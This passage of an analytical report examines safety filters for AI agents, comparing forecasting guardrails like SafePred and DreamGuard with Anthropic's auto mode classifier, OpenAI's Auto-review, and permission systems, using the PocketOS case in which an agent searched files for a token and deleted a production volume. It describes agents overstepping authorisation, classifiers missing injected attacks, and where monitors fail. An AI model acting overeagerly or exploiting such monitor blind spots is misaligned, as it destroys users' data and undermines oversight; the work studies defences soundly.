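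Chen and colleagues stress that a model can predict a state without recognizing the risk it poses. For example, a model could correctly forecast that the computer will run a different version of Python but not identify this as a problem. SafePred therefore has the model check both forecasts against the policies and list any that the action would violate. A fixed rule turns this list into a risk score. If the score doesn't exceed a threshold, the agent may go ahead. Otherwise the model explains the risk, and the agent revises its plan and proposes another action, such as creating a virtual environment. SafePred checks each new proposal the same way, up to a maximum number of attempts.

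The policies serve as a specification, but they are written in ordinary language, so the model also has to interpret them. Chen and colleagues found that if a policy is vague, SafePred may return the wrong verdict even when its forecast is accurate. One policy forbids actions that are irrelevant to the task or work against it, even if they are harmless, which lets SafePred interrupt an agent that keeps repeating a useless step.

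In the main tests, the agent ran on GPT-4o and another model, Qwen3-Max, made the forecasts. On OS-Harm, a set of desktop computing tasks, SafePred raised the share of tasks in which the agent followed the policies from 87% to 99%, and the share it completed from 22% to 35%. On WASP, where web pages contain instructions meant to mislead the agent, compliance rose from 54.8% to 97.6% and completion from 63.1% to 97.6%. HarmonyGuard, a filter that judges each action without forecasting, achieved 93% compliance on both sets, and the agent completed 24% of tasks on OS-Harm and 76% on WASP.

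Foresight should matter most in the 44 OS-Harm tasks that Chen and colleagues selected because the harm would come later, for example from insecure code or a password stored in plain text. The unguarded agent kept to the policies in 41 of these tasks, and with SafePred it did so in all 44. Removing either the long-term forecast or the replanning eliminated this difference. With a general safety warning in its prompt, the agent also complied in all 44 tasks but completed only one. The paper gives SafePred's completion rate on these tasks as 35%, which is the figure for the whole benchmark. The rate calculated from its other numbers is 11 of 44, or 25%, compared with 10 of 44 for the unguarded agent. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that existing benchmarks contain few delayed harms.

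The forecasts also made little difference to verdicts on single actions. When Chen and colleagues had several filters label individual steps from WASP as safe or unsafe, SafePred was right 90.6% of the time and HarmonyGuard 89.5%. Most of the harm in WASP is immediate, so a forecast could add little. SafePred's larger advantage on whole tasks probably came in part from its advice and replanning.

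The choice of forecasting model mattered more. The agent completed 35% and 38% of the OS-Harm tasks with the two strongest models, and between 19% and 24% with the other four, most of which were much smaller. Chen and colleagues explain that the smaller models often lacked the knowledge to predict outcomes and marked reasonable exploration as dangerous. This fits the premise that a filter needs broad understanding of the world.

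### Training a filter on outcomes

SafePred increased the average time per task from 79 seconds to 233. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a faster filter that makes its forecast in numbers instead of words. A language model converts each observation and action into a list of numbers. A small neural network uses these lists to keep a summary of the run so far and to predict what the summary will be after the proposed action. It then calculates two scores from this prediction, one for immediate harm and one for signs that the run is heading towards harm. Each check takes about 25 milliseconds.

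On SafetyDrift, a benchmark in which risk builds up over several steps, DreamGuard intervened in 96.3% of unsafe runs and 3.7% of safe ones. These percentages are consistent with a test of only 27 runs of each kind. Lin and colleagues trained the filter on other runs from the same benchmark. On three other benchmarks, it intervened in 74% to 77% of unsafe runs and 9.8% to 29.4% of safe ones.

On a benchmark of data leaks and stolen credentials, forecasting mainly helped DreamGuard interrupt fewer harmless runs. A version that scored the current state instead of the predicted one caught almost the same share of unsafe runs (76.1%, versus 77.2% with the forecast), but its false positive rate was 25.4% instead of 9.8%.

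Lin and colleagues also retested SafePred, which caught 15% to 38% of unsafe runs and took 7 to 19 seconds per check. They were testing a competitor, and they had it judge recorded runs, where its advice could not help the agent. Even so, the low detection rates are a reason to doubt that SafePred's near-perfect scores would carry over to other tasks.

DreamGuard learned what counts as harm from examples that people had labelled. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues instead trained a filter on what happened in a simulator. Their filter works much like Nakamura and colleagues' filter for robots and substitutes a safer action when necessary. However, it judges the situation from text, such as a description of a car's heading and the distance to each obstacle.

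In the driving simulation, the trained filter used a language model with only about a billion parameters, and its own choices got the car safely to its goal in 77.3% of runs. GPT-5, with minimal reasoning and no special training, succeeded in 39.5% of runs, and GPT-4o in 31.7%. In a shopping task, however, GPT-4o and the trained filter each kept the cart within a $50 budget in seven of eight tests, even though they could remove only five items before checkout. Pandya and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o did well because it had learned enough about shopping from public web pages.

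Their method needs a simulator that reliably reports harm, and the filter learns to enforce only one specification. To learn about `volumeDelete` this way, a filter would need a simulation of Railway's system that included what happens to the backups.

### Whether forecasts make agents safer

Comparing an agent with and without a filter doesn't show what the filter's forecasts contributed. The filter might have helped because it predicted harm correctly, because its advice led to a better plan, or because it stopped the agent from doing much. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore examines three questions separately: how agents and filters use forecasts, whether the forecasts are right, and whether their content affects what the agent does.

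The study used seven language models and two simulated environments. HarnessAudit simulates digital office work with rules about who may use which tools and information, and IS-Bench simulates household tasks with physical hazards. Four of the models acted as agents, and each normally also supplied its own forecasts. Every agent worked under three conditions. In the first, it had no forecasts. In the second, it could request a forecast but could ignore it. In the third, a filter modelled on SafePred checked its actions and blocked those with a high predicted risk.

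The table compares the first condition with the third. The safety score for digital tasks starts at 100 and falls with each violation. For household tasks, the last column gives the share of runs that the agent completed with confirmed safety.

| Agent | Digital tasks: safety score | Digital tasks: completion score | Household tasks: completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0% → 22.4% |
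| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4% → 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3% → 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5% → 26.0% |

Enforced forecasts raised the safety scores of all four agents on digital tasks, though GLM and GPT also completed less of their work. Only Gemini improved on the household tasks, where the measure is stricter because an agent can't score well by doing less.

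Optional forecasts were less useful. On digital tasks, they lowered the safety scores of Qwen and GLM and slightly raised those of the other two models. The agents requested a forecast in only 25% to 47% of digital runs. They usually changed their proposed action after receiving one, but at most one in five forecasts led them to replace an unsafe action with a safe one.

Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. Zhao and colleagues ran Qwen on the digital tasks three times without forecasts, and its safety score ranged from 76.8 to 78.8. In the household tasks, GPT-5.6-Terra completed 22.0% of runs safely when forecasts were available and 27.5% when they were not, but it never requested a forecast, so no forecast can have caused the difference. The gains of Qwen, GLM and GPT on the digital tasks, and of Gemini on the household tasks, are more convincing because they are larger.

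They also made the models process much more text. On digital tasks, the average rose from about 135,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per task to 850,000, or 6.3 times as much. On household tasks, it rose by a factor of about 3.2. The increase came from the forecasts, from repeating the history and the policies for every check, and from revising blocked actions.

### Whether the forecasts are right

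Zhao and colleagues tested accuracy separately, using recorded runs. They gave each forecasting model the history up to some point, the proposed next action and, in some tests, the full safety rules. The model had to predict whether that action, or a particular later one, would break a rule. The later action could be as far ahead as the sixth in digital tasks and the third in household tasks.

The models were often accurate overall but had low recall, meaning they found only a small share of the risky actions. A model can have low recall and still be accurate overall when risky actions are rare, as in Kim and colleagues' test with the pan of wax.

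For several models, recall fell sharply after the first action while accuracy stayed fairly stable. These models also became worse at identifying which rule the agent would break. In some household tests, however, recall recovered at the third action. Giving a model the full rules could improve its recall, but having it work through each intermediate step did not always help. At the sixth action, Qwen3.5-27B was more accurate overall when it worked through the steps, but it found fewer of the risks.

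These results probably make long-range prediction look more important for a filter than it is. Zhao and colleagues give the example of an agent that inspects an internal report, drafts a summary and then publishes it with people's personal details. Predicting the violation at the first step requires predicting the agent's next two choices. A filter that checks every action doesn't need to do that, because it can block the publication when the agent proposes it. The filter needs to predict further ahead only if the harm becomes unavoidable earlier, as it does when an agent changes the computer's Python version. The test doesn't separate these two kinds of case.

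A model can also predict a danger correctly but give it too little weight, and so reach the wrong verdict. In one household run, an agent had to pour water from a kettle into a mug next to a live power strip. The filter blocked the action and advised switching off the strip first. The agent tried, but the simulator didn't allow it, so the agent proposed pouring again. This time the forecasting model's output included the fact that the strip was still live, but it set the risk at 0.45, below the threshold of 0.7. Its stated reasons were that pouring was the core of the task and that careful technique could manage the hazard. The filter allowed the action, and the run failed its safety check.

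### Whether the content of a forecast matters

In their third set of experiments, Zhao and colleagues altered the forecasts before the filter and the agent used them. Four of the five changes removed the explanation, replaced it with unrelated text, replaced it with filler of similar length, or garbled its key words. These four changes affected what the agent received but not whether the filter allowed or blocked the action.

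When unrelated text replaced the forecasts, Qwen's safety score on digital tasks was 88.6, slightly higher than the 85.1 it achieved with normal forecasts, but its completion score fell from 82.4 to 71.9. Zhao and colleagues take results like this as evidence that the safety gains don't depend on the meaning of the forecasts. But the filter still used the original verdicts, so the result supports the narrower conclusion that blocking actions can be enough to raise the safety score, while a sensible explanation helps the agent find another way to finish the task. Gemini, by contrast, scored lower on both safety and completion when the explanation was missing, unrelated or garbled.

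The fifth change reversed the forecast, so the filter blocked actions the model had predicted would be safe and allowed those it had predicted would be dangerous. The table gives safety and completion scores on digital tasks. Its last row comes from a further test in which the filter used the results of a trial run instead of a forecast.

| Condition | Qwen3.5-27B | GLM-5.3-Flash | Gemini-3.7-Flash |
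|---|---|---|---|
| No forecasts | 76.8 safety, 83.6 completion | 64.4 safety, 85.7 completion | 69.5 safety, 88.1 completion |
| Normal forecasts | 85.1 safety, 82.4 completion | 74.5 safety, 77.3 completion | 72.2 safety, 88.2 completion |
| Reversed forecasts | 90.1 safety, 13.7 completion | 87.4 safety, 19.8 completion | 100.0 safety, 4.7 completion |
| Trial run | 84.7 safety, 78.3 completion | 73.8 safety, 78.6 completion | 82.4 safety, 89.7 completion |

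All three agents had their highest safety scores with reversed forecasts, probably because most actions are harmless and a reversed filter blocks most of those. Suppose an agent proposes 100 actions, five of them risky, and the model correctly flags three of the risky ones but also flags two harmless ones. A normal filter would block these five actions and let two risky ones through. A reversed filter would block the other 95 and let three risky ones through. It would be wrong about 96 of the 100 actions but would allow only one more violation. In practice it might allow fewer, because an agent that is blocked from opening a report can't go on to publish it.

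A high safety score is therefore weak evidence that a filter can predict harm, unless the agent also completes its tasks. Even a small gain in safety could come from blocking more actions rather than from identifying harmful ones more accurately. One way to check is to compare the filter with one that blocks the same share of actions at random. It also helps to measure the share of tasks that the agent completes without breaking a rule, as Chen and colleagues did. On OS-Harm, that share rose from 22% to 34% with SafePred but fell to 15% with the general safety warning, even though the warning had raised compliance to 95%.

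For the trial runs, Zhao and colleagues tested each proposed action in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the environment where it couldn't affect the real one, and checked the result against the rules. This gave the filter an accurate account of the action's immediate effects, as far as the available checks could detect them. Compared with normal forecasts, the trial runs raised Gemini's safety score by about ten points but made almost no difference to Qwen's and GLM's, which suggests that poor one-step forecasts weren't the main problem. Violations continued with all three agents, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that checking single actions doesn't guarantee that the whole run will be safe.

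*Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in games, navigation and robot tasks. Agents could try out actions in an exact copy of the environment before acting. Most models performed worse on average with the copy than without it, and the GPT-5 family was the only exception. Some models hardly ever used the copy. Others tried only one possible future, or went ahead with their original plan despite the result. A filter that can block actions doesn't need the agent to heed its warnings, but it still has to draw the right conclusion from each forecast.

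### Language models as simulators

Predicting harm also depends on the more basic skill of predicting what the environment will do next. *From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this skill in five text environments: household tasks, science experiments, a text adventure, a shopping website and a collection of software tools. A model received the history and the next action, and had to reproduce the environment's response exactly.

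Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most accurate model without special training in the first three environments. After three examples, it predicted 77% of responses in the household, 73% in the science experiments and 49% in the text adventure. On the shopping website, the best model reached 66%. For the software tools, which are the closest of the five to Railway's API, no model without special training predicted a single response exactly. Exact wording is a strict standard, since a filter only has to predict whether data will survive. But these predictions also shared few words with the real responses.

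Training on recorded interactions greatly improved predictions. Two small models trained this way correctly predicted over 98% of responses in the household and the science experiments, 77% to 79% on the shopping website and 49% for the software tools. Zhu likewise notes that language models learn something about how the world works from ordinary text, but can predict the effects of actions better after training on records of actions and their results.

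Li and colleagues also tested longer sequences. They had agents carry out tasks inside one of the trained simulators, then repeated the same actions in the real environment. In the household, the science experiments and the text adventure, these actions succeeded 91% to 96% as often as actions that agents chose in the real environment. On the shopping website the figure was 67%. Li and colleagues attribute this lower figure mainly to the site's open-ended nature and varied search results.

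The trained models learned from 40,000 to 70,000 recorded runs in each of these four environments. A company could collect that many records of routine work, but it would have few examples of the rare accidents that a filter most needs to predict.

Newer models don't consistently do better than older ones. In Li and colleagues' tests without examples, GPT-5 was less accurate than the older GPT-4o in three of the four environments where either model got any answers right. With three examples, GPT-5 was more accurate in all four. Some of its errors without examples may therefore have come from having no information about how each environment's responses are worded. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, several models released in 2026 still missed many risks beyond the first action.

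Training for prediction may matter more than a model's age. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) introduced a language model built to simulate agents' environments. When Zhao and colleagues asked it directly about later actions, its recall stayed comparatively stable. None of these studies tested the most capable models of late 2026, which might predict better.

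## What filters on coding agents catch and miss

Anthropic and OpenAI both offer coding agents with built-in action filters and have published the filters' error rates. Each filter uses a language model to judge whether an action would do damage, though neither writes out a separate forecast as SafePred does. The filters' mistakes are therefore evidence about the second premise, that a filter has to tell actions apart by their consequences.

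### How auto mode works

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for the user's approval before it ran a command or changed a file. Users approved 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and over time people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Auto mode, which the company described in March 2026, puts a filter in the user's place. It sorts actions into three tiers:

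1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead without a check. So do specific actions that the user has chosen always to allow.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also go ahead, because developers can review them later in their version control system.
3. A language model, which Anthropic calls the classifier, judges everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

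The classifier works in two stages. In the first, it decides whether to allow the action without reasoning, under an instruction to block when in doubt. If it allows the action, the action runs. Otherwise, the classifier reviews the same material again, reasoning step by step, and gives a final verdict. If it blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and tries another approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user has to take over.

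The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's own commentary or the results of earlier actions. Anthropic removes the commentary so that it can't sway the classifier toward approval, and removes the results because they may contain text planted by an attacker. As a result, the classifier often can't check facts. If the agent proposes to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the job's identifier or made it up.

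More than twenty default rules describe what to block. Many are act rules, such as bans on disabling logs and force-pushing, which overwrites the shared history of a project's code. But the classifier also has to judge what a command will do, however the agent words it, and whether the user authorised it. Anything the agent chose for itself counts as unauthorised until the user agrees. For example, a request to clean up some branches (parallel versions of the code) does not authorise deleting a batch of them.

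One incident Anthropic uses to illustrate these rules resembles the start of the PocketOS accident. An agent got an authentication error and began searching configuration files for other tokens. Auto mode should block such a search because the tokens might belong to a different task, and it doesn't need to predict what the agent would do with them.

### Error rates in March 2026

Anthropic tested the filter on 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work and on 52 dangerous actions that agents had attempted in real sessions. Anthropic calls the dangerous actions "overeager" because the agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user had authorised. The filter blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions and allowed 17% of the overeager ones. It also missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data to outsiders.

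Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous. Out of 100,000 actions, the filter would allow 17 of the 100 dangerous ones and block about 400 of the 99,900 harmless ones, so roughly five out of six blocks would be false alarms. Each false alarm does little harm, since the agent usually finds another way to do the work.

The 17% amounts to about nine missed actions out of 52. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The actions came from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the set probably leaves out harm that nobody noticed.

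On its own, the first stage missed only 6.6% of the overeager actions but blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones. In the example above, it would allow about seven dangerous actions and block about 8,500 harmless ones. Adding the second stage prevents about 8,100 of those needless blocks but lets through ten more dangerous actions, or about one for every 780 blocks prevented. The second stage is worth using only if a dangerous action is, on average, less than 780 times as bad as a needless block. Losing a production database is surely worse than that, but many overeager actions do much less damage. Anthropic advises against using auto mode as a substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems.

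### A comparison with human reviewers

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several paid plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) defends the decision with an experiment on 1,053 testers whom the company hired through a research vendor. While each tester did coding work in a test environment, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

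The testers blocked 143 of these commands, or 13.6%, and the classifier blocked 937, or 89%. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. They blocked only six of the 116 commands that the classifier would have allowed.

The experiment is good evidence that people who approve one request after another are poor filters. It is weaker evidence about developers working on their own systems, because the testers had no code of their own to lose. The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, whereas overeager actions often look like sensible problem-solving. The post gives no false positive rate for either side of the comparison, and Anthropic was reporting on its own product at a time when it wanted customers to accept the new default.

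Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded the severity of any harm and whether the user had explicitly asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. Because the sample included only flagged sessions, neither figure is a rate for all sessions.

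Anthropic has since extended the auto mode default. According to its *Choose a permission mode*, terminal and VS Code sessions start in auto mode from version 2.1.283, and *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) adds that this applies to every plan. Anthropic announced in an update dated 22 October that most of its other Claude apps would also start in auto mode by default on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

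### A test with ambiguous requests

Outside researchers got much worse results from auto mode on a harder kind of task. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests for routine chores: cancelling computing jobs, deleting old branches and stored files, and restarting services. The user's aim was always clear, but many requests left unclear exactly which items the agent should touch. In one, the user asks the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812". The agent may cancel `job-dev-4812-a` but must leave `job-dev-4812-s` running, although both names contain the ticket number.

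The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something. Of these, 142 affected items the user had not authorised, and auto mode allowed 115 of them, a false negative rate of 81%. Auto mode also blocked 22 of the 111 authorised actions, or about 20%.

Ji and colleagues caution that their rate does not contradict Anthropic's 17%, because the two tests measure different things. Anthropic's 52 cases came from ordinary work, while Ji and colleagues deliberately placed authorised and unauthorised items side by side. More than half of the actions in their test were unsafe, which would be very unusual in normal use. Their rate also covers the whole of auto mode, including 93 file edits, 51 of them unsafe, that went ahead under the second tier without reaching the classifier. In the simulated environments, a file in the project folder could hold the list of running jobs, so an edit could do more than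 change code.

The exemption for file edits explains only part of the result. The classifier allowed 64 of the 91 unsafe actions that reached it (70%) and blocked 32% of the safe ones. It blocked more actions when a request concerned production systems or other high-impact targets, but it did little to distinguish safe actions from unsafe ones. Across all actions, the share of unsafe ones that got through fell from 88% to 75% with higher-impact targets, while the share of safe ones blocked rose from 9% to 35%.

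The agent completed 32.8% of the tasks safely with auto mode and 29.7% without it. The study used one agent model, ran each request once and had another model label the actions, though a human checker agreed with 44 of 50 labels. Its results apply to the classifier as it was in April 2026, before the changes Anthropic reported in August.

### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox that limits which files it can change and blocks network access by default. When an action would go beyond those limits, a filter called Auto-review decides whether to allow it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the filter's use at OpenAI with 10,000 actions. Of these, 720 would have gone outside the sandbox, and Auto-review denied seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the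 denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

Auto-review correctly denied 90.3% of artificial overeager cases, a false negative rate of 9.7%. It approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests that users had also approved. Neither figure shows that Auto-review is better or worse than auto mode. Anthropic's 17% comes from real incidents, while OpenAI's 9.7% comes from artificial ones. The 99.1% also measures accuracy only if the users were right to approve, which is doubtful if they approve nearly everything.

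The two filters are hard to test on the same tasks because they inspect different actions. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared auto mode with several other systems but left out Codex, because most of the harm in its tests happened inside the workspace, where Auto-review does not check actions.

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, to directly compare Claude models in auto mode with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. The test covered 72 scenarios in which a third party tried to redirect the agent through text, with ten attempts at each. None of the attacks succeeded against the three Claude models, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of that difference seems to come from the agents, not the filters. Without a filter, the attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average against Claude models and 19.03% of the time against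 GPT-5.6 Sol, so Auto-review stopped more than two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. Anthropic notes that OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review, which could change the results.

### Missed danger and misread permission

Anthropic reports that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger, for example that a command would delete something or force-push, but wrongly treated the action as authorised. The user had asked the agent to "clean up" some proposed changes, for instance, or had approved a similar action earlier. This is evidence against the view that filters fail mainly because they can't foresee what an action will do.

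The figures for the two stages are consistent with this account. The second stage reviews only the actions that the first stage blocks. The false negative rate rises from 6.6% after the first stage to 17% after the second, so about six in ten of the final misses were overeager actions that the first stage blocked and the second allowed. Both stages use the same information, so missing facts can't explain the change in verdict. However, the first stage also blocks uncertain cases, so a block there doesn't prove that the classifier identified the danger.

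The choice of test cases may also make misread permission look more common than it is. Anthropic selected the 52 actions because the agent had exceeded its authority, and in each case a person or a later review had noticed. Damage hidden inside a script would be less likely to be included in such a set. If the misses Anthropic examined were the nine or so from this set, "most" could mean as few as five.

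Anthropic's later changes suggest that missing facts mattered too. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic some of the attacks that the classifier missed. In response, Anthropic mainly gave the classifier more information about its surroundings. Auto mode now checks whether a repository is public before the agent sends code to it, and whether there is any uncommitted work (changes not yet recorded in the project's history) before the agent runs a command that could discard it. The share of attacks that the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%. Among attacks that Anthropic had never received, the updated classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

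This improvement can't all be credited to better facts, because Anthropic added new rules about sensitive data in the same round of changes. The facts also concerned the present, and predicting that confidential code will leak takes very little foresight when the repository it is sent to is known to be public. The harder part was recognizing that a repository's visibility was worth checking, which Anthropic's engineers did in advance. A filter improved this way depends on its authors to think of each relevant fact, which is difficult in an open environment.

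Anthropic's classifier did worse on the overeager cases when it could also read the agent's commentary and the results of the agent's actions. Anthropic suspects that the longer record was harder to read and gave the agent's framing more influence.

Wu and colleagues built 102 tasks in which the user asks the agent to run a program that also destroys a file it should leave alone. Each task has a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless program, so the two differ only in what happens when the command runs. When they ran auto mode with GPT-5.6 Luna as the classifier, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with 71.6% when the same agent had no filter. Auto mode blocked 3.9% of the safe twins.

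They then varied what a language model received before it approved or blocked a command. For predicted effects, the model read the command and the files it referred to, then forecast what the command would do. For observed effects, the command first ran in a sandbox that could undo it, and the model received a short report of what had changed.

| Information given to the model | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
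|---|---|---|
| Command only | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| Whole conversation | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Whole conversation and predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Whole conversation and observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| Command and observed effects | 1.0% | 0% |

Forecasts prevented about as much harm as observation did, since the gap between 3.9% and 7.8% is only four tasks. But with forecasts the model still blocked most of the safe twins. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the uncertainty of predictions. The model could predict that a program might destroy something, but could not rule this out when the program was harmless. On these tasks, then, the model was limited by its knowledge of consequences, and weak forecasts led to false positives.

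The last row of the table shows that, with observed effects, harm was rarer when the model did not receive the conversation. This may be another effect of permission, since the user had asked for the program to run and the model may sometimes have taken that as consent to whatever the program did. But a filter can't solve this by ignoring what users want. Anthropic tried a classifier that received only the agent's actions. It had the fewest misses, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

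The two outside tests' results differ partly because of their design. Wu and colleagues kept the request the same and varied its effects. In Ji and colleagues' tasks, the effects are easy to predict, since either job will stop, but the user has not always authorised stopping it. Neither test shows how often each problem arises in ordinary work. Even in Ji and colleagues' tasks, the classifier may have lacked facts as well as judgement. They point out that checking authorisation would require it to reason about the state of the environment, such as which jobs belong to the user, and auto mode withholds most of that information.

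The second premise is therefore incomplete. A filter that correctly predicted every consequence of cancelling a job would still need to check whether the user wanted it cancelled. Checking permission can't replace predicting consequences either, because users authorise tasks and leave most of the steps to the agent. If a filter blocked every step the user had not named, the agent could hardly work. The filter has to estimate how dangerous a step is to decide whether it needs explicit consent, and then compare what the user agreed to with what the step will do.

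In the PocketOS case, a filter could have blocked the deletion simply because nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. If Crane had asked the agent to remove any volumes no longer in use, the same request to Railway would have looked authorised. The filter would then have had to check whether anything still depended on that volume.

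## Filters that try to do without prediction

Some safeguards stop harmful actions without predicting their consequences. Railway could have refused the PocketOS request because the token was not meant for deleting volumes, or it could have kept the data for two days so it could be restored. Neither measure requires any knowledge of car-rental firms. Researchers have also proposed penalising agents for changing too much, and limiting how many actions they may take before a person steps in. If such methods are reliable, the second premise is wrong, because a filter would not have to distinguish actions by their consequences.

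### Narrow permissions

Under the principle of least privilege, an old rule of computer security, a program gets only the permissions its task requires. If Crane's token had allowed only the domain changes he created it for, Railway's server would have checked `volumeDelete` against a short list of domain operations and refused the request because it wasn't on the list.

Railway's customers could not create such a token. Railway's *Public API* lists three types available in the dashboard, which work across a whole account, in one workspace, or in one environment of a project. A token for the staging environment would have stopped the agent from deleting the volume, which belonged to production. But a token for managing production domains has to work in production, where it would probably have allowed the deletion too. In the forum thread *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents*,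 the user dimau asked for a read-only token to give an agent, and another user answered that Railway has none. Railway says outside apps can request viewer, member or admin access to a project, but none of these levels is limited to managing domains.

Other companies divide permissions by operation. In Appwrite's *Scopes*, a permission such as `project:databases.read` names an action, and the user chooses which projects it covers. Crane called for the same approach after the accident, with tokens that customers can limit by operation, environment and resource.

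A defender of the second premise can reply that the author of the rule did the predicting. That is convincing for a ban, which covers only the dangers its author thought of. But the author of a list of permitted operations needs to know much less. Crane could have limited his token to domain operations without knowing about `volumeDelete`, and the limit would also have blocked any destructive operation that Railway added later. He would have chosen the permitted operations based on what the task required, without considering what harm the others might do.

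The reply still has some merit, because permitted operations can do damage. For example, removing the wrong domain could take a rental firm's booking page offline. Whoever allows an agent to remove domains has either judged that risk acceptable or overlooked it.

### Predicting what a task needs

Least privilege is harder to apply to agents than to ordinary software. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) explain in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that a phone app's developer chooses its permissions in advance, and a reviewer can read the code to check whether the app needs them. An agent has no fixed code to check, and it wasn't built for one purpose. If a user asks it to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a website for managing software projects, the agent needs permission to open the issue and write in the comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the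 issue, the agent no longer needs permission to write. So someone has to predict from each request which permissions the agent will need.

This prediction is usually easier than forecasting harm, since it concerns only the task and not everything the task might affect. If the list is too short, the agent gets stuck and the user notices at once, but nobody may notice that a list is too long until there is an accident. Developers therefore have a reason to grant too much, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) observes that they are tempted to do so from the start because a flexible agent is valuable. It recommends judging permission systems by their false denials and the burden on users as well as by the attacks they prevent.

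In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) had a language model write the permissions. In their example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. The first rules allow the agent only to search for that email. In the list, Alice asks for a summary of recent emails, posted to the user's account on Slack, a messaging service, so the language model proposes rules that allow reading emails and posting to Slack. Once the agent has looked up the account name, the model narrows the Slack rule to that recipient.

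An ordinary program compares each new set of rules with the old one. If *A*(*P*) is the set of tool calls that rules *P* allow, the program accepts new rules *P′* automatically only when

*A*(*P′*) ⊆ *A*(*P*),

so that every call the new rules allow was already allowed. Any extension requires approval. The system blocks a call that no rule allows, so if one of the emails contains an attacker's instruction to forward the inbox, the agent can't obey it, because nothing in the rules allows sending email.

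Progent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which outsiders plant misleading instructions, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on a second benchmark, ASB. The agents completed about as much of their work as before. The first set of rules, written from the user's request alone, reduced the AgentDojo figure to 2.5% by itself.

In these tests, Shi and colleagues imitated a careless user by setting the system to approve every extension. The guarantee that permissions never grow without approval therefore contributed nothing to the results, which reflect how well GPT-4o writes rules. When a person reviewed the initial rules and every extension, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of rule changes were extensions, so the reviewer did not have to approve every step.

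No attacker was involved at PocketOS. The agent ran into an error and chose a destructive repair by itself. If a language model had been updating the rules, it might have accepted the agent's reasoning and proposed allowing `volumeDelete`. Whoever approved the change would then have needed to know what was on the volume. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) addresses the related problem of agents that pick a more powerful tool than the task requires. It proposes training them to tolerate temporary failures and seek more privileges only as a last resort. A fixed list of permissions still restricts the agent when such training fails.

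### When one permission covers everything

A list of permitted actions prevents a forbidden effect without prediction if no permitted action or combination of them could produce that effect in any circumstances. Adding a domain can have only a few effects. Running a program can do anything that the agent's account can do, and anything that can be done with a password within the agent's reach. A coding agent is of little use if it can't run programs, but a list that includes "run a program" excludes almost nothing.

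A developer can respond by having a filter judge each program, as auto mode does, but the filter must then predict what the program will do. The alternative is to shrink *E*(*a*) by running all programs in a sandbox with no network access and no passwords. This requires no prediction and suits an agent that writes and tests code in one folder, but an agent that has to release the code or repair a live database needs access to the systems it could damage. The limits also have to cover everything the agent can find. PocketOS's agent was working in staging, but it could read a file containing a token for the whole account.

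Permissions that are harmless separately may also be harmful together. If one agent can read customer records and another can email outsiders, the first can leak the records by sending them to the second. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes that a company check for such combinations across its agents before deploying them. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) proposes reducing the number of combinations by showing an agent a high-risk tool only when its next step requires the tool and someone has authorised it. Both approaches depend on a description of what each tool can do.

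### Making actions reversible

On 1 May 2026, Railway announced in *Changelog #0288* that volumes deleted through the API would remain recoverable for 48 hours. Abdelwahab describes the general aim as keeping the point of no return as far as possible from a single click.

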